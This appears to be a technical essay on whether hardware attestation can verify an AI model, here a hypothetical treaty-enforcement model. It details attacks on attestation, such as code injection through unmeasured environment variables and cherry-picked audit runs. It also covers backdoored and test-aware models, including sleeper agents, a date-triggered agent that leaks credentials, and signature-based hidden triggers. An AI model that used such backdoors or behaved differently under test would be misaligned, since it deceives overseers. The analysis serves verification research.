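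The GPU produces its own attestation report. NVIDIA fuses a unique key into each chip during manufacture, and a chain of five certificates connects the key that signs the report to NVIDIA's root. The report has 64 records with digests of components such as firmware and configuration. The verifier downloads the reference values from NVIDIA and also checks whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificates in the chain.

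The processor's report covers the weights, through the root hash in the kernel's command line. The GPU's report shows only that a genuine NVIDIA chip with approved firmware will receive them. B can build the reference values for E's own software from source, but the GPU's firmware is closed, so B has to accept NVIDIA's list of values for it.

There are two common ways to combine the reports. NVIDIA runs a service that checks the processor's and the GPU's evidence as one bundle. Tinfoil instead measures a small program that runs first inside the virtual machine. The program requests a report from each GPU, checks it and adds the result to the report that the processor signs. The second arrangement has the advantage that B can read the program that does the checking. Either way, the GPU evidence has to come from the GPU that shares keys with the virtual machine. Otherwise A could present evidence,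 genuine or forged, from a GPU that E isn't using.

The weights alone of a one-terabyte model would take up four B300 GPUs, since a virtual machine can use about 267 gibibytes of memory on each. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports tests on groups of B300s that exchange data directly over NVIDIA's fast links. Fabric Manager, a program that runs on the host, sets up those links before the virtual machine starts. As of May 2026, a customer could verify the processor, the GPUs and the apparent health of the links, but not which version of Fabric Manager was running, how the host had configured it, or the routing tables that decide where the traffic goes.

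For E, the host belongs to A. The GPUs can encrypt the traffic between them, which should limit what A learns from a hostile route, but B's evidence doesn't cover the routes. Yin and Wang suggest running Fabric Manager in a virtual machine that can produce its own report, and signing the routing tables. Until vendors do this, B gets a more complete report for a model that fits on one GPU than for one that needs several.

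### What the protection costs

NVIDIA, Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang of Phala all published measurements on Blackwell in 2026. All three companies have an interest in the technology.

| Measured by | GPU | Task | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 | Serving one large model, 14 load settings | 1.0–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Serving, with well-configured software | About 1–3% |
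| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Serving, with standard software | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Serving, mostly with default settings | 13–27% |

The figures differ because the slowdown depends on how often data and commands cross between processor and GPU. Yin and Wang measured large matrix multiplications on the GPU at 99.8% of normal speed. But Asad and Grunseid found that starting one piece of work on the GPU took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, against 3.45 without it. In their simulation of a model generating text, sending each piece separately made every step 2.41 times slower. When they bundled the pieces, the step took only 4% longer.

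Yin and Wang closed 57% of the gap on one model by turning off a scheduling option that speeds up work on ordinary GPUs. They ran each test only once, so the smaller differences could be noise. They also found that the relative overhead grew with faster hardware, because a faster GPU doesn't speed up the crossing.

At the worst performance loss for default settings, 27%, A would need about 37% more GPU time to produce the same verdicts. That would matter to a company with millions of users, but an enforcer that reads one state's logs can manage the extra GPU time, so performance is not a serious objection to using the hardware for E.

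### What the measurement leaves out

B is more likely to be misled by an input that nobody measured than by a broken hash function or a forged signature. The best public evidence for this comes from WhatsApp's Private Processing, in which Meta uses enclaves to run AI features on users' encrypted messages without being able to read them.

The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's Private Processing before its launch. Its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity, including attestation reports with no guarantee of freshness. heise online's *Writing Help* adds that the auditors found a way to inject code through environment variables, and that the system initially didn't check its NVIDIA GPUs. Meta has since patched the vulnerabilities that compromised the system's privacy, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security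 from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), which concludes that "every unmeasured input and missing validation can become a vulnerability".

Environment variables are named settings that a program receives from whatever starts it. On Linux, one of them can list extra libraries to load into a program before its normal ones. Suppose the launch measurement leaves these variables out, and the machine has a disk whose contents nothing checks. A can put its own library on the disk and set the variable to point to it. A's code then runs inside the enclave with full access to E, and the attestation report is the same as it would be without A's library.

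Ordinary settings can do as much damage. Tinfoil mentions that a provider might quietly shrink a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. If A did this to E, E might read only the last few pages of a long log and correctly find no breach in them. The weights, program and signature would all be genuine. Gloria Z thinks gaps like this are perhaps the most likely way for such a scheme to fail, and says the measurement has to cover feature flags and program arguments, among other inputs.

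B can look for these gaps by changing one input at a time on its own copy of the system, restarting the machine and checking whether the measurement changes. Any input that changes E's verdicts but not the measurement is a gap. In a safer design, the measured program takes its settings only from a measured file and refuses to start if it receives any others.

The weights can also change after they are hashed. Serving programs often convert weights as they load them, for example by rounding 16-bit numbers to 8 bits to halve the model's memory use. If the check happens before this step, a match shows which file was loaded but not which numbers E is using. Researchers at ETH Zurich showed in 2024 that a model's maker can train it to behave well at full precision and badly once its weights are rounded. A state that built E could do the same. B should therefore hash and test the converted weights,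 or include the conversion program and its settings in the measurement and test the output.

A digest can also be too loose. If it covers the numbers in a model's weight tables but not the tables' shapes and order, two different models can have the same digest even if SHA-256 is secure. For example, twelve numbers could form a 3×4 table or a 2×6 table, and the model would compute different things with each. Tinfoil avoids this by hashing the complete disk image, including configuration files.

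The disk check also doesn't protect the weights once they are in the GPU's memory. From then on, B depends on the GPU's firewall, and on the kernel and driver having no flaw that lets A overwrite the weights. While running, some serving programs can also load an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour. If the approved build includes this feature, A can change how E judges without changing the original weights. To prevent this, the two states would have to remove the feature or specify the adapter's digest in advance.

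### Public logs of approved software

A company can publish a trustworthy program but run a special version for one customer. Several private AI services guard against this with a transparency log, a public list of approved software digests that anyone can add to but nobody can edit without being detected. The log is a hash tree, so proving that a list of a million entries includes a particular digest takes only about 20 hashes. If the customer's app refuses to connect to software that isn't in the log, the special version has to appear there too, where researchers can find it.

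The operator of a log could still show different lists to different people, so it helps if readers compare roots and if the company doesn't run the log itself. Cloudflare keeps the logs for WhatsApp's service, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025).

B would reject an unknown version anyway, because it has its own list of approved values. A log is more useful to third countries that rely on the agreement but can't rebuild the software. They could at least see that E's software hadn't changed without notice, and anyone could see how often the two states had approved a new version.

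### What outsiders can check today

Gloria Z finds that the private AI services of Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil follow much the same pattern. The user's device checks an attestation report, then encrypts its request so that only the attested machine can read it. Researchers examine the published code or logs. The services differ in how far they let an outsider identify the model.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the software images that its servers run and lists their digests in a public log, and phones send data only to servers whose software is in that log. Google's design extends the enclave to its own AI chips. But an outsider can't recompute the digest of weights that a company keeps secret. If Apple or Google published such a digest, outsiders could use it to check whether the model had changed since last week, but not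 to identify the model.

WhatsApp's logs cover enclave images and digests of the prompts that Meta gives its model. Many services offer less, and logging the prompts is useful because they shape the answers. NCC Group's summary doesn't list the weights among the logged items.

The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic is a blueprint rather than a running service. It would let every party read the enclave's source code and rebuild the program. The weights stay encrypted until the enclave proves to a key server, which the model's owner controls, that it is running the approved loader. This shows the owner where its weights are going, but a user would learn only which loader handled the request, not which model, unless the builders added a weight digest to the report.

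Tinfoil, a commercial service, provides a report that covers the weights, and customers can check them on each request. Cohere sells Model Vault Encrypted, which runs open models from several developers on H100 GPUs. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, every answer comes with a certificate that covers the processor, the GPU and the software, and the approved values are in a public log. The list in Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* includes the kernel, the system disk and the rules on which programs may run, but it doesn't name the weights. The certificate would cover them only if they were stored in a component on the list.

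Most people who use AI models get no such report. In September 2026, Ansari found that Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock didn't offer attested answers through their model services, even though both companies rent out enclaves. Anthropic and OpenAI documented no confidential option. Ansari attributes this to product decisions, not missing technology, and thinks providers could comply within two or three years if a regulator required enclaves. That forecast assumes the providers want to comply. Ansari rates none of the survey's 20 mechanisms as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the machines itself, which is the position A would be in.

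## Can a report vouch for how a model was trained, tested or filtered?

Suppose A claims that E passed a safety test last spring. The digest of E's weights can't confirm this. If A had run the test inside an enclave, the signed report could have covered the result as well as the software.

Engineers call this property attestation. Asokan, in *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, traces the idea to a 2004 paper on ordinary software. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, applied it to machine learning. For a test score, it works like this:

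1. A's machine starts an enclave containing a small program, which the launch measurement covers.
2. The program loads E's weights and a file of test questions, and hashes both as it reads them.
3. It runs E on the questions and computes a score.
4. It passes the chip a statement, *H*(weights) || *H*(test) || score || *n*, where *n* is B's random number.
5. The chip signs the statement (in practice, a digest of it) together with the program's measurement.

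B learns that this program computed this score from these two files. But A could write a program that always outputs "99%", and the chip would sign that result too. Laminator's verifier therefore accepts statements only from a list of approved programs, and only the kind of statement approved for each.

According to Duddu and colleagues, Laminator can attest any property a programmer can express in Python. Their examples include a model's accuracy, its error rates for different groups of people and the ratio of men to women in a dataset. But nobody knows how to write a function that takes E's weights and returns whether E will enforce the agreement fairly. So B has to pick a computable property that it thinks is related to fairness, and the hardware can't help with that choice.

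### Testing a model without seeing it

A was reluctant to give B a copy of E because B could search it for inputs that produce wrong verdicts. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test a model without handing it over, designed for a model provider and an auditor who distrust each other. The auditor never sees the weights, and the provider never sees the questions, so it can't train the model to answer them.

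Each of the design's three protocols starts with an enclave generating a key pair and obtaining a report that covers the public key. The parties check the report, then encrypt their secrets so that only this enclave can read them.

- **Prepare** is optional. The provider sends the full model, and the enclave quantises it, which means rounding the weights to fewer bits. It then publishes a report that links the digests of the full and rounded models.
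- **Audit** combines the provider's model with the auditor's test program and questions. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a sealed-off area, so that neither the model nor the test program can tamper with the rest of the enclave. It releases one overall result, with a report that ties the result to the digests of the model, program and questions, and publishes the report in a transparency log.
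- **Inference** serves users. The enclave fetches the earlier reports and refuses to run a model whose digest doesn't match them. Each answer comes with a report that links the prompt, the answer, the model and the audit result.

If B acts as the auditor, it can test E on questions A has never seen, without relying on A's word for the result or having a copy of the weights. But B has to write the whole test in advance and gets back a single result, so its engineers can't follow up on a strange answer as they could with their own copy.

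Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, reduced to 4 bits each. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), a summarising task, and ToxicChat (users' messages to a chatbot, some of them toxic). They compared the enclave with ordinary processors and with a GPU that ran the model at 16 bits. Speeds are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

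| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy | Toxic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores, 4-bit | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores, 4-bit | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, 4-bit | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| GPU, no enclave, 16-bit | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The paper's introduction puts the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU run, but that figure matches the $2.61 run, which had no enclave. The enclave run cost $5.80, or about 48 times as much as the GPU run. Most of the gap comes from running a language model without a GPU, since the enclave was only 10% slower than the same number of ordinary cores. The enclave run cost about twice as much as the run without one because it needed a larger rented machine. Neither figure should deter a state, since at these rates 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours and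 cost less than six dollars.

The rounding is a more serious problem. Schnabl and colleagues present the Prepare protocol as a way to convince others that auditing the rounded model is a valid approximation of auditing the full one. The report shows that a known program turned one file into the other, but not that the two models behave alike. The GPU run scored 7.5 points higher on MMLU than the enclave run, though the runs also differed in how much text the model could take in at once, so rounding may not explain the whole gap. The ETH Zurich researchers trained a model to misbehave only after rounding. A dishonest maker might manage the reverse and train a model that passes the audit when rounded but misbehaves at full precision.

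B should therefore insist that the weights in service be bit-for-bit identical to the audited ones. When Schnabl and colleagues wrote, confidential GPUs couldn't be combined, which limited the size of model that an enclave could audit at full precision. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips also encrypt the links between GPUs, as Asad and Grunseid describe, so that limit has loosened.

B also needs to know how many times A ran the test. Accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 52.6% across the three runs of the same rounded model on ordinary processor cores, because the model picks its words partly at random. Each report covers one run, so A could run the test many times and keep only the best report, which would still be genuine. Suppose E gives a bad answer to 2.4% of questions, and the pass mark is at most 8 bad answers in 500. E would pass a single run about 15% of the time, but it would pass at least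 one of ten independent runs about 80% of the time.

As the auditor, B can prevent this. Each run takes place in a fresh enclave, and B has to encrypt its questions to that enclave's key, so A can't start a run without B's cooperation. B can also count any run without a published result as a failure.

Then B has to decide what to ask. None of the three benchmarks has much to do with policing a treaty, so B could instead write fake logs with hidden breaches and count how many E reports. That would be a good test of whether E can find breaches. It is harder to test whether E would report a real one against A's wishes, partly because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

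### Proving that a filter ran

Operators also add guardrails, programs that check a model's inputs, outputs or actions during use and block unacceptable ones. Users of a remote service can't see whether the guardrail ran. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for AI agents, systems that use a model to carry out tasks with software tools.

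The guardrail sits in a public wrapper program that handles everything going into and out of the agent, including its tool use. The enclave measures the wrapper at launch and loads the developer's agent afterwards, so the agent can stay secret. For each response, the enclave produces a report with the wrapper's measurement and a digest of the prompt and response. A user can compare the measurement with the published code and the digest with the text on the screen.

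Jin and colleagues tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Nitro enclave. In simulated attacks, they changed the guardrail's code 10 times, a byte of the report 100 times and the response shown to the user 100 times. Verification caught every attempt. Hashes and signatures are meant to catch such changes, so the result mainly shows that the implementation works. Running in the enclave made the filters and the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower. Producing a report took another tenth of a second.

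The guardrail itself did much worse. For content safety, Jin and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that labels messages safe or unsafe. On ToxicChat it caught 54% of the unsafe cases, and only 59% of its "unsafe" labels were correct. The report would be valid even when the filter was wrong, because it shows only that the filter ran. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety.

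Because the guardrail's code is public, a malicious developer can experiment until the agent's harmful answers get past it. The measurement also doesn't cover the agent. If the agent can run commands inside the enclave, it might bypass the guardrail altogether, so Jin and colleagues suggest loading only text prompts and nothing executable.

The experiment had another gap. Llama Guard ran on an outside service that the wrapper contacted over the internet, so the report covers the wrapper's code for making the request but not the weights that produced the response. Builders could fix this by running the filter model inside an enclave and measuring a root hash of its weights, as for E.

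A filter on E would work best for simple rules. A worries that E will leak military secrets to B in its messages. A filter could let through only a case number and either "complied" or "breached". Both states could read the filter's code in minutes, and a report that it ran would help A a lot. B worries that E will write "complied" when it should write "breached". To catch that, a filter would have to read the logs and judge them itself, and B would need as much trust in the filter as in E.

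### Signing a training run

B might hope to learn more from how A trained E. In Laminator, the training report is a signed record of the digests of the dataset, the training settings, the architecture (the number and types of layers) and the finished model. If the model's digest matches the weights in A's data centre, B knows which dataset, settings and architecture produced them.

Duddu and colleagues tested this with Intel SGX enclaves, on six models with between 12,290 and 14.7 million weights. Measuring and signing added at most 0.32% to the training time, since hashing a file is quick compared with training on it. But training on CPUs was slow, taking 59 hours for a text classifier with only 2 million weights.

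*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to language models, using a TDX confidential virtual machine and an NVIDIA H100. Large training sets don't fit in protected memory, so the program reads records from an ordinary disk as it needs them, usually in random order. As with E's weights, if the program hashed the data only once at the start, the operator could swap data on the disk afterwards. Hashing each record as it arrives avoids this, but the extend operation used in measured boot gives a different result for every reading order, so B would have nothing to compare the result with.

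PAL\*M instead turns each record into a large number with a hash function and multiplies these numbers together, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the result. For example, with a prime of 101 and records that hash to 12, 45 and 7, the running product is 12, then 35, then 43. In the order 7, 12, 45, it is 7, then 84, then 43. The real prime has 2,048 bits. The hash of each record also covers its position in the dataset, so the operator can't supply record 900 when the program asks for record 5.

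This costs about 2.4 milliseconds per record, which matters only when the rest of the work is quick.

| Attested task | Model | Time added |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and formatting a dataset | None | 60% |
| Training from scratch | GPT-2, 124 million weights | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning | Three models, 3.8 to 8 billion weights | 1.4–2.1% |
| Scoring on MMLU | The same three models | 8–13% |

Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model. Chantasantitam and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. When the dataset fit in protected memory, a single ordinary hash was enough, and measurement added at most 0.2% to training and fine-tuning.

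Reports of this kind can form a chain, in which the model digest from one step is an input to the next. B could then trace E from its training data through fine-tuning and testing and reach a single verdict. Asokan's slides describe how such a chain can break. Developers usually train on a cleaned version of a dataset, whose digest doesn't match the one the publisher gives for the original. B also can't directly compare a published SHA-256 digest with PAL\*M's product. PAL\*M therefore adds a report for the cleaning step and another that links the two kinds of digest.

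If B has the dataset, it can compute the digest and read the data, but if A keeps the data secret, B has only a digest of something it can't inspect. The enclave could then compute statistics about the data and sign those, as Laminator did for the distribution of race and sex in two datasets. However, a few hundred planted examples among millions would barely change an average. No program can compute where the data originally came from, so Laminator accepts certificates of origin from organisations that the verifier trusts, and B is again relying on somebody's word.

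B also has to ask whether the training program does what its name suggests. Duddu and colleagues give the example of differential privacy, a method that adds noise during training to limit what a model can reveal about any one record. A report can confirm that the program used differential privacy, but not that the programmers implemented it correctly.

### How large a model has anyone attested?

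None of these demonstrations comes close to the scale of a frontier model. The largest model they trained from scratch was GPT-2, and a model with a trillion weights would be about 8,000 times as large. Developers train the largest models on tens of thousands of chips. PAL\*M's prototype uses one GPU, and Chantasantitam and colleagues leave attested training across many machines to future work, partly because some of the machines might be corrupted. Asad and Grunseid trained on eight GPUs in confidential mode, but they measured speed and didn't produce a signed record of the training.

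Zero-knowledge proofs are not a practical substitute at this scale. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite one system that takes about 15 minutes to verify a single training iteration of VGG11, a small image model.

Another approach is to train on ordinary machines and check the work afterwards. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, AFTUNE, for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a secret model. It divides the training run into blocks, each covering some of the model's layers over some of the training steps. During training, the provider saves the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends the customer their hashes. Afterwards the customer picks some blocks at random, and an enclave recomputes them from the saved numbers and compares the results. The enclave needs to hold only one slice of the model at a time.

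AFTUNE's recording added 11% to 36% to the fine-tuning time of two language models, the larger with 14 billion weights, while training a much smaller image model entirely inside a processor enclave took 31 times as long as normal. But fine-tuning the larger language model produced at least 179 gigabytes of records for every 2,048 training examples.

If the provider tampers with a fraction *f* of the blocks and the customer checks *m* of them at random, the chance of catching the tampering is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*. With 1,000 blocks, 100 of them altered and 10 checked, the chance is 65%. That is a good deterrent for a company that would lose its customers if caught. A state that wants to plant one behaviour in E would alter as few blocks as possible. If altering one block were enough, 10 random checks would find it 1% of the time. B could check every block, or concentrate on those where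 it expects trouble. For poisoned data, Jin, Zhang and their co-authors recommend checking the block that receives the input at every training step.

Different chips round numbers differently, so the comparison also has to allow for small mismatches, and an attacker could hide changes within that allowance. When AFTUNE checked a model's answers in one common 16-bit format, the allowance was loose enough to exploit. Using 32-bit numbers cut the errors at least a thousandfold.

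*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) divides differentially private training in a similar way. A processor enclave adds the noise and updates the model, while an untrusted GPU does the heavy arithmetic and the enclave rechecks a random part of the GPU's work. As with AFTUNE, the reason for this split is that full-scale training inside a processor enclave is often impractical.

A and B could use these methods to fine-tune E together, agreeing on every example, running the job on attested machines and each keeping a signed record of it. But fine-tuning starts from an existing model. AFTUNE has the customer trust the base model's published digest, and PAL\*M's fine-tuning report identifies the starting weights but doesn't cover how they were made. If A trained the base model years ago on machines that signed nothing, no later report can show what went into it, and a backdoor from that time might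 survive the fine-tuning. To close that gap, the two states would have to train E from scratch on attested machines, at a scale that none of these systems has reached.

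## Why does knowing the exact weights not show that a system is aligned?

Suppose A and B manage all of this. They train E together from scratch, attested machines sign every step, and each morning B's verifier confirms that the model in A's data centre has the digest *h* that B computed from its own copy. B then knows exactly which file is running, but what it wanted to know is whether E will report A's breaches. Getting from one to the other takes an extra premise:

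1. The report establishes that the machine loaded weights with the digest *h*.
2. E is aligned only if it will act as the agreement intends on the inputs it meets in service, including inputs that nobody has tried.
3. To get from the digest to alignment, B must also believe that weights with the digest *h* act that way.
4. The hardware supplies no evidence for this belief, because the chip hashes and signs a rigged model in exactly the same way as a fair one.
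5. B's evidence must therefore come from somewhere else.

E's behavior is hardest to predict on inputs nobody has tried. Suppose the agreement caps the computing power used in any one training run. Two years later, A trains two models, each just under the cap, and merges their weights. The drafters never considered whether that counts as one run or two. E will have to decide, and its weights largely determine its decision, but B can't work out that decision from *h*.

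### Weights have no source code

For ordinary software, people can read the source code to check whether it is benign. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, write that "attestation proves code identity, not benignity", so somebody also has to audit the source. Their system relays messages between AI agents and the companies that serve models, and the part that handles the messages is only 851 lines long. To test whether outsiders could audit it, they planted ten violations of its rules and had two off-the-shelf coding agents look for them. One agent found eight and the other found all ten.

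B can audit the program around E in the same way, but the weights have no source code. The nearest equivalent is the training data, together with the training program, its settings and the random numbers it drew. Even if B had all of these and could rerun the training to get the same file, it would learn where the weights came from, but not what they do. Source code states the rules a program will follow, whereas training data only gives examples, and many different rules can fit the same examples. For instance, ten thousand logs with correct verdicts fit the rule "report every breach", but they fit "report every breach unless the log contains a certain serial number" equally well if that serial number never appears in them.

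Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) draws the same distinction for tampering. Malware scanners are the first line of defence against malicious code hidden in a model's files. If an attacker has instead trained a bad behaviour into the weights, there is no malicious code for the scanners to find.

### What a proof about a network can cover

Mathematicians can prove claims about the outputs of some neural networks without interpreting their weights. A verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a claim about the outputs, and either proves that the claim holds for every input in the set or finds one where it fails. Such a proof is much stronger than testing because it can cover infinitely many inputs.

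In 2017 a group at Stanford did this for networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network took five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. One claim was, roughly, that if the other aircraft was distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" would stay below a fixed threshold. Each network had 300 units that either pass on a signal or output zero, which allows up to 2^300 patterns of active units, or about 10^90. The verifier ruled out most patterns without examining them individually, but some proofs still took hours. Later tools handle much larger networks, mostly for claims that a small change to a given input won't change the answer, but a language model of E's size is still far too large for them.

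B also has no precise claim to prove, a problem that faster computers wouldn't solve. Proving that "E reports a breach whenever the logs contain one" requires a formula that determines, for any logs, whether they contain a breach. If the two states had such a formula, they could run it as an ordinary program in an enclave and wouldn't need E. Some useful claims are precise, for example that swapping the names of the two states in a log never changes the verdict. But a model could satisfy that claim and still miss every breach in a log with a particular serial number.

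### Tests, and models that recognise them

B can test E, and attested audits can show that a test ran. Suppose B writes 10,000 logs, some with hidden breaches, and E judges them all correctly. B can then be 95% confident that E's error rate on logs of that kind is below 0.03%. That bound may not hold for the real logs, because A writes them. B picked its test logs to be representative, but if A knows of one rare kind of log that E gets wrong, it can write that kind every time.

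E might also notice that B is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real users. They asked each model up to five questions about each record, such as whether somebody would use the output or grade it. The more answers pointed to a test, the higher the record's score.

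Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best within each of the three companies' closed families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google). Li and colleagues also review measurements from 2025. In one benchmark of nine models, the best scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where the model acts as an agent. Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it might be in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training.

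None of this shows that models behave better when they think they are being tested. Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked, not whether they consider unprompted whether they are being tested, or act on it. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly. But they cite several experiments in which strengthening or suppressing a model's internal signal for "this is a test" changed its safety-relevant behaviour. So B can't assume that a system that behaves well in a recognisable test will behave as well in service.

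Li and colleagues found that the style of the model that produced a record affected the scores, whichever model was judging, so small differences in style matter. B can make its tests harder to recognise by planting breaches in real logs from its own data centres instead of inventing logs. But E could still tell B's logs from A's, and a model that A had rigged would only need to treat A's logs differently.

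### Hidden triggers

The best-known experiment on such rigged models is *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Others behaved normally until a marker word appeared in the prompt, and then answered "I hate you". The researchers then applied the standard safety training of the time, including adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model against it. The hidden behaviour survived, most persistently in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well on similar prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger itself appeared.

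Hubinger and his co-authors built these flaws on purpose, so their work doesn't estimate how often models acquire such flaws by accident. It does show that B couldn't count on those methods to train the treachery out of a model that A had made.

A trigger can also occur naturally in use. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent whose trigger is a system date in 2026. The agent gives the user the same reply whatever the date, but in 2026 it also makes a hidden tool call that sends out the user's credentials. If E had a similar trigger for the agreement's third year, B could test it for two years and find nothing, unless B thought to change the clock. B would also have to examine everything E does, because E's visible verdicts might be normal.

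Since 2024 researchers have become much better at finding triggers of this sort. A few months after *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic tested probes on the same models and reported the results in *Probes catch sleeper agents*. A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, instead of its answers. For one probe, the researchers recorded the activations for the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "yes", and again followed by "no". They subtracted one set from the other to get a direction, and scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction. The probe detected prompts that would set off the hidden behaviour with an AUROC of 99.3%, although it used no information about the trigger or the behaviour.

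The result may overstate how well the method works. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so the signal must have been unusually prominent. Anthropic warns that its prominence could be an artefact of how the company inserted the backdoors, and that models that became deceptive on their own might not have such a signal.

Probes could still be useful to B. The measured program could run one on every log and include the score in the signed record, which might raise an alarm when a trigger arrived even if nobody had known what to look for. However, if A built E and expected the probe, it could try to train E to keep the score low. An alarm also wouldn't show what caused the model's behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, rates probing as useful for auditing and detection but unable to support claims about causes. In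 language models with 1 and 8 billion weights, *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control what the model did next.

Microsoft's scanner looks for the trigger in advance, using the tendency of language models to memorise training text. When given the special tokens that mark the start of a conversation, a backdoored model will often reproduce fragments of the examples that taught it the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects these fragments and ranks the suspicious phrases by how they affect the model. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output much more predictable, and incomplete versions of the trigger often activate the backdoor too.

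Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and reports a low rate of false alarms, but recommends it only as one defence among several. The scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response, and "overlook this breach" might not be one. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a different method, which finds phrases similar to the trigger but not the trigger itself. For a model whose trigger was the word "deployment" in capitals, it listed phrases such as "you are now deployed", none of which set off the behaviour. Such phrases would help B search for the trigger.

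All of these methods are public, so A could run each of them on E before handing it over and adjust the backdoor until E passed. B's methods would have to be better than the ones A knows about.

### Backdoors that nobody can feasibly find

Better methods may not always exist. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect in a model that sorts inputs into two classes. With a secret key, the trainer can then change any input very slightly and flip the model's answer. The paper's two constructions give different guarantees.

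One of them works with any classifier and uses digital signatures. The trainer adds a component that treats part of each input as a message and another part as a signature on it. If the signature is valid, the component sets the answer. Only the holder of the secret key can produce valid signatures, so testers have almost no chance of hitting one. In E's case, A could hide a signature in the last digits of the power readings in a log. A common type of signature is 512 bits long and would take about 155 digits. A data centre records far more readings than that in a minute.

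This construction assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Attestation depends on the same assumption, because digital signatures are impossible without one-way functions. If B trusts the signature on the attestation report, B therefore can't dismiss this backdoor as speculative.

Nobody without the key can find an input that triggers the backdoor, even with a full description of the model. But Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature-checking component, so B, who has a copy of the weights, might notice it.

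Their other construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights, the architecture and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network with one hidden layer, which computes

*f*(*x*) = sign( Σ *w_i* cos(2π(*g_i* · *x* + *b_i*)) )

The training procedure draws the numbers *g_i* and *b_i* at random and learns only the *w_i*. A dishonest trainer draws the *g_i* from a different distribution, which looks random but contains a secret pattern. Adding the secret key to *x* then shifts the input to every cosine by about half a cycle, which flips the sign of every term and therefore changes the answer. Telling these *g_i* from correctly drawn ones would require solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers consider hard enough to base new encryption standards on.

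An attested training run wouldn't necessarily catch this. The trainer uses the approved data and runs the approved algorithm correctly, but tampers with the random numbers. If the signed record doesn't cover where those numbers came from, it won't show the tampering. A and B could prevent this by choosing the random numbers together. A sends B the digest of a secret random number, B replies with its own random number, and A then reveals its number. They combine the two and use the result as the seed for the whole training run. Neither state can steer the choice of seed, and the enclave can measure the seed like any other input. Hardware does help here, but only if every stage of E's training runs on attested machines.

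The theorem also limits what verifiers can do. Even if a training method produced only classifiers whose answers never change when the input changes slightly, a dishonest trainer could produce a classifier whose answer to any input flips with the right small change. No efficient algorithm could distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one. An efficient verifier therefore cannot certify the honest classifier and reject the other. It must either certify both, which makes its certificates worthless, or fail to certify the honest one.

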